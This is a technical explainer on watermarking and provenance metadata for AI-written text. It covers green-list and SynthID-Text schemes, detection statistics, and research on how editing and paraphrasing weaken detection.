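# Limits of watermarks and provenance metadata for AI-written text under editing

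## How machine-written text is marked and how detectors are judged

Text watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the words a language model writes, so that someone with the secret key can later recognise the text as machine-written. Signed metadata leaves the words unchanged and attaches a cryptographically signed record of origin to the file. Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini models since 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced in August 2026 that it would do the same, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in October. Both were responding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine.

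OpenAI introduced its watermark in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, warning that text watermarking and detection "remain early technologies with significant limitations". Editing accounts for many of those limitations. People shorten, correct, translate and reword a model's output, and most changes destroy a little of the watermark's pattern. How much of the pattern remains depends on how it was put into the text.

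### Where the room for a mark comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which set off much of the later research, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

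Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" has almost no chance of coming next, but "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and the model uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding tokens, which form the watermark's context window. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the computation at each position and count how often the text agrees with it. Some designs, such as the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, also use the key to select certain tokens and make them more likely.

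Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed an early scheme of this type at OpenAI in 2022, writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the detector needs only the tokens and the key, not the user's prompt. He adds that the watermark need not lower the quality of the text, because nearly every output was already one draw from an enormous number of possible texts, all about equally good.

A watermark can be added only where the model has a choice of what to write next. Entropy measures how much choice there is. For a next token with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Two equally likely words give one bit. If one word has a 99% chance and another 1%, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits, and a certain word gives none. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there is no choice for a watermark to influence. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking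 for LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a request for Shakespeare's most famous saying, where the best reply is "To be, or not to be" and marking it would be pointless.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two reasons why low-entropy (highly predictable) text is hard to watermark. A person and a machine will continue it in the same way, so their writing is hard to tell apart, and forcing a different token to insert a watermark damages the text. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, Srinivasan (2024) ranks kinds of writing by this measure, with a children's story easy to mark, code and mathematics homework harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence impossible.

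Anthropic expects code to carry a weaker watermark than most other text because code often has to be exact, but Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy in its variable names, its spacing and the many equivalent ways of solving a small problem. Both may be right about different programs, and a detection rate measured on essays is a poor guide to how well detection works on either kind.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* treats entropy, the randomness used in producing a text, as growing roughly in proportion to the text's length. A long, fairly predictable report can therefore carry a detectable watermark even when an unpredictable two-line message cannot.

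### Five ways to recognise machine-written text

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, compares five approaches, including watermarks. A watermark is in the choice of words, so it remains when someone copies and pastes the text. The provider has to add it while the model is writing. The code that adds it is usually separate from the model's parameters, so anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model can leave that code out.

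Signed metadata contains a digital fingerprint of the exact content and a signature that only someone with the signer's private key can produce. If a single character changes, the text no longer matches the fingerprint, and copying the words into a new document leaves the metadata behind. Content Credentials, the metadata records of the open C2PA standard, work this way.

Developers can also build a mark into the model's weights, for instance by training the model on watermarked text or by adding keyed random noise to some of its parameters. Every copy of the model then carries the mark, so this approach suits open-weight models. But Puccetti finds it weaker than an ordinary watermark, because detection takes longer passages and further training can erase the mark.

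A provider can identify text from its own models without marking it if it stores everything they generate and searches for passages that closely resemble the text in question. Keeping such a store is hard to reconcile with European data-protection law, which lets users demand the deletion of their conversations.

Classifiers identify machine-written text by its style. Developers either train them on large collections of human and machine text or use a language model to measure how probable the words are, since machine text tends to be more predictable. Commercial classifiers such as GPTZero and Pangram work without help from the company whose model wrote the text. They have no watermark key to check, however, so they can rely only on how closely the text resembles machine writing. Puccetti reports that paraphrasing and unfamiliar subject matter both weaken classifiers.

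### Detection as a statistical test

A test for a watermark starts from the null hypothesis that the text was produced without the key. Suppose that at each position, the key splits the vocabulary into two new equal halves, and the watermarked model prefers one of them. Someone who doesn't know the key will choose from the preferred half about 50% of the time.

Puccetti compares two short passages about turtles. In the unmarked passage, 51 of 91 tokens fall in the preferred half, and in the marked one, 72 of 100 do. By chance, an average of 50 tokens in 100 would fall there, with a standard deviation of 5. A passage's score is the number of standard deviations its count lies above the chance average, which is 4.4 for the marked passage and 1.15 for the unmarked one.

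The p-value is the probability that a text written without the key would score at least as high. It is 0.124 for the unmarked passage and about five in a million for the marked one. The probability that a human wrote the text also depends on how common marked texts are among those tested, so it differs from the p-value, though people easily confuse the two. The detector reports a mark when the score is above a threshold. The choice of threshold fixes the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged. With a threshold of 4, as in the turtle example, that share is in theory about 3 in 100,000.

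The theory assumes that unmarked text behaves like coin tosses, but repetition can break this assumption. If "Obama" falls in the preferred half after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name will score too high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a repeated phrase only once, but a calculated false-positive rate still needs to be checked against real human writing.

The detection rate is the share of marked texts that the detector finds. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small language model continue about 500 news texts for 200 tokens each, and at a threshold of 4 they detected the mark in 98.4% of the continuations. When they excluded the quarter of the texts with the lowest entropy, they detected it in all 375 that remained.

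A detection rate has to be read alongside a false-positive rate, because anyone can raise detection by lowering the threshold. A detector that flags every text finds 100% of the marked ones. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, and 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Flagging texts at random 17% of the time would also catch 17% of marked texts, but it would wrongly flag 17% of unmarked ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the 17% detection rate shows a signal that is weak but still well above chance.

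Why should changing a quarter of the words do so much damage? Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, a statistical analysis of the type of mark that OpenAI uses, treat editing as the replacement of marked tokens by tokens that have nothing to do with the key. Each position yields a number Y between 0 and 1, and the two hypotheses are:

- without the mark, Y is uniform, so every value is equally likely;
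- with the mark, after editing, Y has the density (1 − ε) + ε f(y).

Here f is the pattern that the watermark produces, and ε is the share of positions where that pattern survives. For low-entropy tokens, f is almost flat, so even an unedited position adds little evidence.

The turtle passage shows how a falling ε affects the score. A marked text with 72% preferred tokens reaches a score of 4 after about 83 tokens, on average. As editing lowers ε, the share of preferred tokens above one half shrinks in proportion, but the score grows only with the square root of the text's length. If half the positions survive, the text must therefore be four times as long to reach the same score.

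Changing a word can also remove the mark from the words that follow, because it is part of their context window. With a window of four tokens, a token keeps its mark only if it and the four tokens before it are unchanged. If a quarter of the tokens are replaced at random, only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of positions keep their mark, and the passage would need nearly 1,500 tokens for detection. OpenAI's scheme differs in its details, so this arithmetic does not reproduce the 17%, but it shows how modest editing can defeat a detector on a short passage and fail to do so on a long one.

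Researchers usually judge detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, which may be too high in practice. A university that checks 10,000 honestly written essays at that rate should expect to flag about 100 of them. Srinivasan doubts that 1% is good enough for education or spam filtering, and Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one error in a million. With stricter thresholds, detectors miss more machine-written texts, especially short ones. Researchers rarely test passages shorter than 30 to 50 words, because detection drops sharply below that length.

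Even fully stated rates do not show which of two systems is better. The 98.4% came from a strong watermark on news text generated by a small 2022 model, so comparing it with OpenAI's 80% does not prove that the older method is better.

### Removal, forgery and four kinds of editor

Removal means editing a marked text until the detector no longer finds the mark. A careful subeditor can do this by accident. Forgery means making a text carry a provider's mark when the provider's model did not write that version of the text. A forger might imitate the pattern in new text, or take a marked text and reverse its meaning by changing a few words.

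In 2024 Srinivasan considered removal a more likely attack than forgery and called forgery's future importance speculative. Two years later Puccetti counted forgery among the main obstacles to adoption, because it could expose a provider to legal consequences for text its model did not generate.

How well a mark holds up depends on who is editing. Four kinds of editor form a ladder:

1. The copier pastes the text exactly as the model delivered it.
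2. The light editor corrects, cuts and rewords by hand but leaves most of the words standing.
3. The paraphraser has another model reword or translate the whole text.
4. The expert knows how the mark works, or works it out through repeated queries, and keeps going until it is gone.

Copying the text removes the signed metadata but keeps the watermark. Anthropic says only that the watermark will probably not disappear completely after light editing. OpenAI's 17% figure suggests that this is little assurance for a short text. A quarter of a 200-token passage is about forty words, and a careful writer could ordinarily change that many in an afternoon of revision.

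In reports about the paraphraser, "paraphrasing" can mean either localized changes or having another model reword the text, and a result for the first does not show how a watermark performs against the second. In a 2024 statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*, OpenAI described an earlier watermark of its own as effective against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but conceded that it was less robust when someone used a translation system or had another model reword the text.

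The ladder ranks editors by the damage they can do, and more damaging edits don't always take more effort. Revising forty words by hand is more work than pasting the whole passage into a second chatbot. Anthropic observes that after a complete rewrite it is arguable whether a text still counts as AI-generated. That is fair when a person has rewritten it, but if another model has, the text is as machine-written as before and the first provider's mark may be gone.

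### What a result can mean

A positive result shows only that the provider's model probably processed the text, or part of it, at some point. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. If Claude only proofreads a person's draft, it may change too few words for the detector to register, so the draft can test negative.

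A mark does not prove that an AI drafted the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of press officers who draft a release themselves, ask Claude to tidy it, and may find that it now bears an AI signature. A mark also does not prove that the current wording is the AI's. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that people may later alter marked text, excerpt it or combine it with other material. A detected mark could also be forged or occur by chance.

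A negative result is even weaker evidence. The passage may be too short or too heavily edited, or it may come from a model that did not yet mark its text. Anthropic adds that some of its older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the random sampling settings. Above all, each key belongs to one provider, so a correctly working Anthropic detector should return a negative result for an essay written entirely by Gemini.

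OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) follows this logic for images. When the company's public checker finds neither metadata nor a watermark, it gives no definite answer about whether OpenAI's tools made the file. Puccetti is less careful about provider logs, describing a system that labels a text human-written whenever the search finds no match. Such a result shows only that the provider's store holds nothing similar enough. A person or a competitor's model may have written the text, or thorough paraphrasing may have changed the provider's output too much to match.

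## The green-list watermark and the dispute over paraphrasing

A negative result can mean that editing has destroyed the watermark, and much of what researchers know about when this happens comes from one design, the green-list watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in January 2023. Its detector only counts tokens, so anyone can calculate how a given amount of word-by-word editing will change the result. The effect of rewriting by a second language model is much harder to predict, and a dispute over whether the watermark survives such rewriting began within two months of publication.

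### From green tokens to a score

The software goes through four steps for every token the model writes:

1. It combines the secret key with the last h tokens of the text (the context window) to produce a number.
2. That number seeds a random number generator, which sorts the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The model scores every token as usual, and the software adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of each green token.
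4. The standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues first describe a stricter version that bans red tokens altogether. It is easy to detect but produces poor text, because it might forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

The bonus avoids this problem. Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 for δ = 2. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the model gives a red word 99% and a green one 1%, the green word rises only to about 7%, so the model still chooses the red word nearly always.

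To test a text of T tokens, the detector rebuilds the lists from the key and the text, counts the green tokens g, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

This is the score from the turtle example, written for a green list of any size. Suppose T = 200, γ = 0.5 and g = 130. The expected number of green tokens by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2, just above the usual threshold of 4.

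### What replacing words does to the score

Each replaced token also spoils the marks of the h tokens after it. If an editor replaces a fraction r of the tokens at random, a fraction (1 − r)^(h+1) of the marks survives, and z is multiplied by that same fraction.

If someone replaces a quarter of the words in the passage that has 130 green tokens, 0.75², or 56%, of the signal survives with a context window of one token (h = 1), and z falls from 4.2 to about 2.4. With a window of four tokens (h = 4), 0.75⁵, or 24%, survives, and z falls to about 1.0, a score that plenty of human writing would reach by chance. Because z grows with the square root of the length, getting back to 4.2 takes a text 1/0.56² ≈ 3 times as long when h = 1, or roughly 630 tokens instead of 200, and about 18 times as long when h = 4, or roughly 3,550 tokens.

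This calculation assumes that the edits are random and independent of each other, that the new words are chosen independently of the key, and that the watermark was equally strong throughout the text. It also assumes that every token in the window affects the green list. Real edits are often clustered, which makes the watermark easier to detect. Someone who rewrites 50 tokens in a row and leaves the other 150 unchanged breaks only 54 positions at h = 4, so z falls to 3.1 instead of 1.0.

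Detection after editing also depends on the starting score. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues with δ = 2, the average 200-token text had 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z of 8.4. Randomly replacing a quarter of its words would lower z to 4.7 at h = 1, still above the threshold, but to only 2.0 at h = 4.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (Kim, An and Han, 2026) reports measurements that can be used to check the formula. Diffusion language models fill in tokens out of order instead of strictly from left to right, but the paper's detector counts green tokens in the usual way. Kim, An and Han had one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, answer 150 prompts in up to 256 tokens each, replaced 20% of the tokens at random, and ran the detector at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The predictions below multiply the average score before editing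 by 0.8^(h+1) and assume that scores vary around the result with a standard deviation of 1.

| Context window h | Average z before editing | Predicted detection after editing | Measured detection after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 44% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 3.78 | 35% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 3.52 | 19% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 3.66 | 13% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 3.42 | 8% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 3.37 | 5% | 5.3% |

The formula's close agreement with the measurements is partly luck, since the same assumptions predict 86% detection for unedited text at h = 1, where Kim and colleagues measured 77.3%. Still, robustness clearly falls as the window widens, about as steeply as the formula predicts.

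A wider window makes the green lists harder to infer. With h = 1, each list depends on a single preceding word, so an outsider who collects enough marked text can work out which words tend to follow which, and can then remove or forge the watermark more easily. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend a window of two or three tokens for the basic scheme. They also describe a variant in which the key picks just one of the earlier tokens to help set the list. Changing one token in a window of four then breaks the mark at a given later position only a quarter of the time.

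Kim and colleagues mention a watermark with no window, which would withstand editing better because it uses the same random green list at every position. Replacing a quarter of the words then removes only a quarter of the signal, and the passage needs to be about 1.8 times as long to make up for it. However, the favoured words are easier to discover because they are the same everywhere, and a person whose subject requires some of them will keep using them. A provider could get a similar result without changing the sampling by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt to prefer certain words.

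### Two attacks and a reply

In their first paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark against a small language model that replaced scattered stretches of text. In March 2023, two other groups tested it against models that could reword whole passages.

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser. They trained it on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels, which express the same meaning in different words. They then used it to paraphrase 300-token texts and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate. For text from the model GPT2-XL, the mildest rewording lowered watermark detection only from 100% to 97.1%, while the strongest setting, which also reordered the content, lowered it to 57.2%. For text from the larger OPT-13B,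 the strongest setting lowered detection from 99.9% to 52.8%.

Krishna and colleagues called watermarking the most resilient of the detectors they tested, although these results are sometimes remembered as its defeat. The accuracy of DetectGPT, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to its words, fell from 70.3% to 4.6% on the same GPT2-XL texts. They proposed searching the provider's stored outputs as a better defence.

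Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, were more pessimistic. In their main experiment, OPT-13B continued news articles for about 300 tokens, again with a false-positive rate of 1%. One pass through DIPPER lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one pass through LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an ordinary small chat model, lowered it to 54.6%. Two passes brought it below 50% in every setting, and five brought it below 20%. For passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did no better than guessing after repeated rewriting. They also argued from theory that detection gets harder as machine text comes to resemble human text.

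Sadasivan and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight. Human raters gave 89% of the DIPPER rewrites one of the top two grades on a five-point scale for grammar and style, but gave only 70% those grades for preserving the content. The other 30% had drifted noticeably from the original, which would hardly matter to a spammer but might matter to a student or journalist, because finding the errors takes work.

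After one pass of DIPPER, detection of OPT-13B text was 52.8% in one group's study and 80.7% in the other's. The difference is probably due to how heavily DIPPER rewrote the text, since Krishna and colleagues measured 84.8% on the same model at a moderate setting.

The reply came in June 2023. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, accepted that rewriting weakens the watermark but argued that it seldom removes it. A paraphrase usually keeps names, technical terms and stock phrases, and the marks inside these survive with them. Even a slight excess of green tokens becomes visible in a long enough text. If each token is a fraction ε more likely to be green than chance, the detector will on average reach a score of z after

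T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ) tokens.

With γ = 0.25, a text needs 1,200 tokens to reach a threshold of 4 if 30% of them are green instead of 25% (ε = 0.2), and 4,800 if only 27.5% are green.

They tested this on text by LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model, with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and mostly a one-token window. They had DIPPER and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, rewrite the text. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After rewriting, the AUC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. However, GPT-3.5 tended to summarise, cutting 600-token passages to about 300 on average, so its results at the longer lengths come from the smaller number of rewrites that stayed long.

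For their best-known result, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked fourteen graduate students to try to remove the watermark from answers by rewording them while keeping the meaning and length, with a $100 prize for the best. The students weakened the watermark more than either machine paraphraser did, but the researchers could still detect it after about 800 tokens on average, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

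The test conditions favored detection. The text came from Vicuna, a chat model, with δ raised to 4, which multiplies the weight of every green token by about 55 instead of 7.4. At that strength, readers preferred the unmarked answer in 62% of comparisons. From 2,758 answers, the researchers picked 60 that were long enough, read naturally enough and started with a z above 9, reasoning that a weak watermark would leave little to remove. They also counted tokens across all the passages each student had rewritten, so the 800 tokens are one person's combined work on several texts. A single reworded answer of 200 to 300 words would usually have fallen well short of that. One skilled writer did not submit enough text for detection, while two others kept so much of the original wording that about 250 tokens were enough to detect the watermark.

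### How both sides can be right

The critics asked whether the watermark could be detected in one passage of a few hundred tokens, while Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked how much text is needed before the evidence becomes convincing. Both answers are consistent with the square-root rule. A rewrite can leave too little signal to detect in a 300-token essay, but the same level of signal across ten such essays makes detection nearly certain.

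Which of these matters depends on who is checking. A platform that suspects an account of posting machine-written reviews can pool hundreds of posts, but a teacher with one essay cannot pool anything. Pooling also works less well if the person wrote some of the texts, because unmarked tokens dilute the watermarked ones. If someone writes another 600 tokens around the passage with 130 green tokens, there are still about 30 extra green tokens, but the standard deviation doubles and z drops from 4.2 to 2.1. In their reply, Kirchenbauer and colleagues added a detector that searches for the stretch of text with the highest score, which helps most when only a tenth of a document carries the watermark. It needs a stricter threshold because searching many stretches makes a high score by chance more likely.

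The choice of measure also made the two sides look further apart than they were. Krishna and colleagues recommended reporting detection at a fixed low false-positive rate, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all human writing. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate finds only about 20% of marked texts at an AUC of 0.85, about 30% at 0.9, and 50% at 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 would find fewer than 1% of marked texts.

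Real scores don't follow these curves exactly, but the conversion suggests that the defenders' AUC of just over 0.85 at 200 tokens is no better than the 53–57% detection the critics reported at 300 tokens. The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts for single short passages.

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) later addressed this weakness by replacing the context window with a long sequence of secret random numbers. The detector slides the text along this sequence to find the best match, so inserting or deleting a word shifts the alignment without spoiling the marks after it. With text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the detector could find the watermark from 35 tokens, at a false-positive rate of 1%, after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. Under the green-list formula, replacing that many tokens would leave at most 36%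 of the signal, even with a one-token window.

But with Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, Kuditipudi and colleagues could detect only about a quarter of the answers at the same rate, even before any editing. The answers had a median length of about 100 tokens. They attributed the poor result to low entropy, because a chat model has fewer plausible next words at each step than a model that only continues a text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had raised δ to 4 because they met the same problem with Vicuna. Most early robustness figures came from models that only continue text, not from the kind of chat models people use.

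### The 2026 evaluations

Newer tests on chat models have been unfavourable to the watermark. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an organisation check its own documents for a provider's watermark without showing the provider the text. The system uses green lists, with a two-token window by default. On unedited text, it detected 99.4% of 200-token passages by the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-3B, with the false-positive rate set to 1 in 100,000.

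Luan and colleagues then tested VOW and five older schemes on edited answers from the chat version of the same model. One edit replaced 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, VOW, two versions of the original green-list watermark and a scheme with a neural-network detector detected more than 85% of the texts if they were long enough. The sliding-sequence watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues stayed below 70%. It also took 24 seconds to check a 500-token text, compared with a sixteenth of a second for VOW.

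To test paraphrasing, Luan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna each rewrite the answers at roughly their original length. VOW then detected fewer than 10% of the rewritten answers at a false-positive rate of 1%, whichever window it used, and the researchers conclude that none of the schemes remained reliably detectable. The signal was strongest with a one-token window and almost gone with a four-token window, an order the edit formula predicts.

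Luan and colleagues measured lower AUCs for the same green-list schemes than Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in 2023, even when paraphrasing with the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Better paraphrasers therefore can't be the whole explanation. The text being watermarked had also changed. A modern chat model's answers probably start with a weaker watermark, so the same rewriting leaves less of it.

Kim and colleagues reached a similar result with diffusion models. They tested 270 watermarked answers of up to 256 tokens from LLaDA-8B-Instruct at a false-positive rate of 1%. Detection rates on the intact answers were 96.3% for an earlier green-list watermark for diffusion models and 98.5% for their own. Both rates stayed at 70% or higher after random deletion, insertion or replacement of 20% of the tokens, but fell to 8.5% and 4.1% respectively after a paraphrase by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, another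 open-weight chat model.

In practice, the detectors missed more than nine in ten of the paraphrased texts, even though their AUCs in the same test were 71% and 67%. A reader could mistake those AUCs for the share of paraphrased texts caught.

A provider can make the watermark stronger up to a point, and a higher starting score leaves more of the signal after any edit. But the bonus pushes the model away from the words it would have chosen, and performance drops first on tasks that require exact output. Luan and colleagues found that one version of the original green-list scheme reduced Qwen's success on a set of programming problems from 54.9% to 45.7%, and on school mathematics from 81.1% to 75.6%. With VOW at its default strength of δ = 3, the success rate on the programming problems was 50.0%. Lowering δ to 2.5 raised that to 53.7% and cut detection of unedited 200-token texts only from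 99.4% to 98.7%. The weaker setting is the obvious choice for a company that sells a coding assistant, but it leaves less of the signal after an edit.

Robust variants can also fail less visibly, by flagging more unmarked texts than the set false-positive rate implies. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million unmarked texts should produce about 10 false alarms. The basic green-list detector produced 10 and VOW produced 6, but the variant in which the key picks one earlier token produced 136. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had favoured that variant in 2023 as harder to decode and more robust.

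### Marking sentences instead of words

All of these schemes hide the watermark in the choice or order of tokens, which a paraphrase changes. Other researchers have tried to attach it to the meaning, which a paraphrase is supposed to keep. In a typical sentence-level watermark, the model writes a candidate sentence, and a second network turns it into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The key divides the space of possible meanings into favoured and unfavoured regions. If the sentence lands in an unfavoured region, the software discards it and the model tries again. The detector counts favoured sentences much as a green-list detector counts green tokens.

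A reworded sentence usually stays close to the original in this space, so it will often remain in the same region. Luan and colleagues cite several designs of this type as attempts to survive rewriting, but neither they nor Kim and colleagues included one in their comparisons. Both groups' poor results after paraphrasing therefore apply to marks on tokens, and a sentence-level mark may well do better.

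A sentence-level watermark, however, gives the detector less to count, because a text contains far fewer sentences than tokens. If half of the space is favoured and all n sentences land there, the score is √n, so even an unedited passage needs 16 sentences to reach 4. A 200-token answer has perhaps ten. If paraphrasing pushes a fifth of the sentences into unfavoured regions, the requirement rises to about 44 sentences, or some 900 tokens. Smaller favoured regions would reduce the number of sentences needed, but the model would have to discard more drafts. The model also has to be free to say something different, and a contract summary or an answer to a factual question leaves little room for that. An editor can also merge or split sentences, which changes the units that the detector counts.

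## SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

The green-list watermark makes a model less accurate on code and mathematics. Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to avoid that loss. It keeps the model's probabilities the same on average and changes only how the software draws a token from them. Google has used it in the Gemini app since May 2024, and Anthropic began using a version of it in Claude in August 2026.

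### Aaronson's proposal

In 2022, while on leave at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson proposed computing the random numbers from a secret key. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The game is still as unpredictable, but someone who knows pi can later recognise its digits in the list of moves.

*Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the academic blog Blopig, describes Aaronson's rule. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number u between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the highest value of u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. To anyone without the key, each token still appears with its usual probability.

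The detector recomputes u for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − u). In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In marked text, a choice between two equally likely words adds 1.5 on average, because the software took the word with the larger u. After 200 such choices, the total averages 300, about 7 standard deviations above the average of 200 for unmarked text. A word that the model was certain to choose adds 1 on average, as in unmarked text.

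By November 2022, an OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had built a watermarking prototype. Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal. He expected the signal to survive if someone inserted or deleted a few words or reordered some sentences, but not if another AI paraphrased the text. OpenAI did not release the prototype. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson attributes this partly to the company's fear that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. He calls the method Google later put into Gemini "extremely similar" to his own.

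### A tournament with four candidates

In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) replaced Aaronson's rule with a knockout tournament. The key and the last four tokens give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1 for each round. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

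A tournament of two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose the model has three possible words after "The weather today was cold and", and the key gives them these scores:

| Word | Model's probability | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Chance of winning with these scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0 | 1 | 36.25% |
| overcast | 30% | 1 | 0 | 20.25% |
| windy | 20% | 1 | 1 | 43.5% |

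The software draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". In round 1, "overcast" beats the first "grey" and "windy" beats the second. In round 2, "windy" beats "overcast" and goes into the text. A different draw could have produced a different word, and four copies of "grey" would have produced "grey" whatever its scores.

The last column of the table follows from a formula in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). Each round changes a token's probability from p to

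p(1 + g − r),

where g is the token's score in that round and r is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1. In round 1, r is 0.5, so "windy" rises from 20% to 30%. In round 2, r is 0.55, and "windy" rises to 43.5%.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Drawing all the candidates would take more than a billion draws per token, but the software can get the same result by updating the probabilities of the whole vocabulary round by round. On Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google, 30 rounds added 0.57% to the time per token.

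### Scoring a text

The detector recomputes the 30 scores of every token and averages them. In unmarked text each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is close to 0.5. A 200-token text has 6,000 scores, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.0065. Flagging texts of this length when their average exceeds 0.515 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

How far marked text rises above 0.5 depends on how much choice the model had. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the expected score of the chosen token as

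(3 − C)/4,

where C is the probability that the two candidates in a match are the same token. If they are the same, the winner's score is a coin toss. If they differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do. For the three weather words in round 1, C is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the expected score is 0.655. If only one word is possible, C is 1 and the expected score is 0.5, so the token carries no mark.

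Each round uses up some of the available choice, so later rounds add less signal but just as much noise. Omidi and colleagues prove that, when the detector takes a plain average of the rounds, adding rounds improves detection up to a point and then worsens it. Dathathri and colleagues also propose a weighted average and a Bayesian score, which is trained on marked and unmarked text and gives the probability that a text is marked.

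The Bayesian score produced the paper's main detection results, but its false-positive rate can no longer be calculated from chance alone. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) point out in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* that the score is trained by comparing one model's watermarked answers with human writing. The detector can therefore learn some of that model's style along with the watermark, which makes it partly a classifier.

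### What "distortion-free" promises

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if each token's probability, averaged over all keys, is the same as it would be without the watermark. In the weather example the watermark more than doubled the chance of "windy", but with another key, or other preceding words, it would have favored a different word. A token's score g is 1 half the time, so it averages 0.5 over all keys. So does r, the average of the scores weighted by probability. The two cancel in p(1 + g − r), leaving p, so "windy" still has a 20% chance when averaged over all keys.

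The cancellation requires exactly two candidates per match. For example, suppose one word has a 90% probability and its only alternative has 10%. In a match of two, the likelier word wins 99% of the time if only it scores 1, 81% if only the other word does, and 90% if they tie. Ties occur for half of all keys. Averaged over all keys, the likelier word wins 90% of the time, which equals its original probability. With three candidates per match, the three win rates become 99.9%, 72.9% and 90%, and the average drops to 88.2%. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as an option for providers who want a stronger watermark and will accept some loss of quality.

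Anthropic says its watermark will not make Claude choose an obscure synonym such as "nubilous" over "overcast". Under the tournament method, a few combinations of key and context would strongly favour even that word. But these are so rare that, on average, Claude should use it no more often than it would without the watermark.

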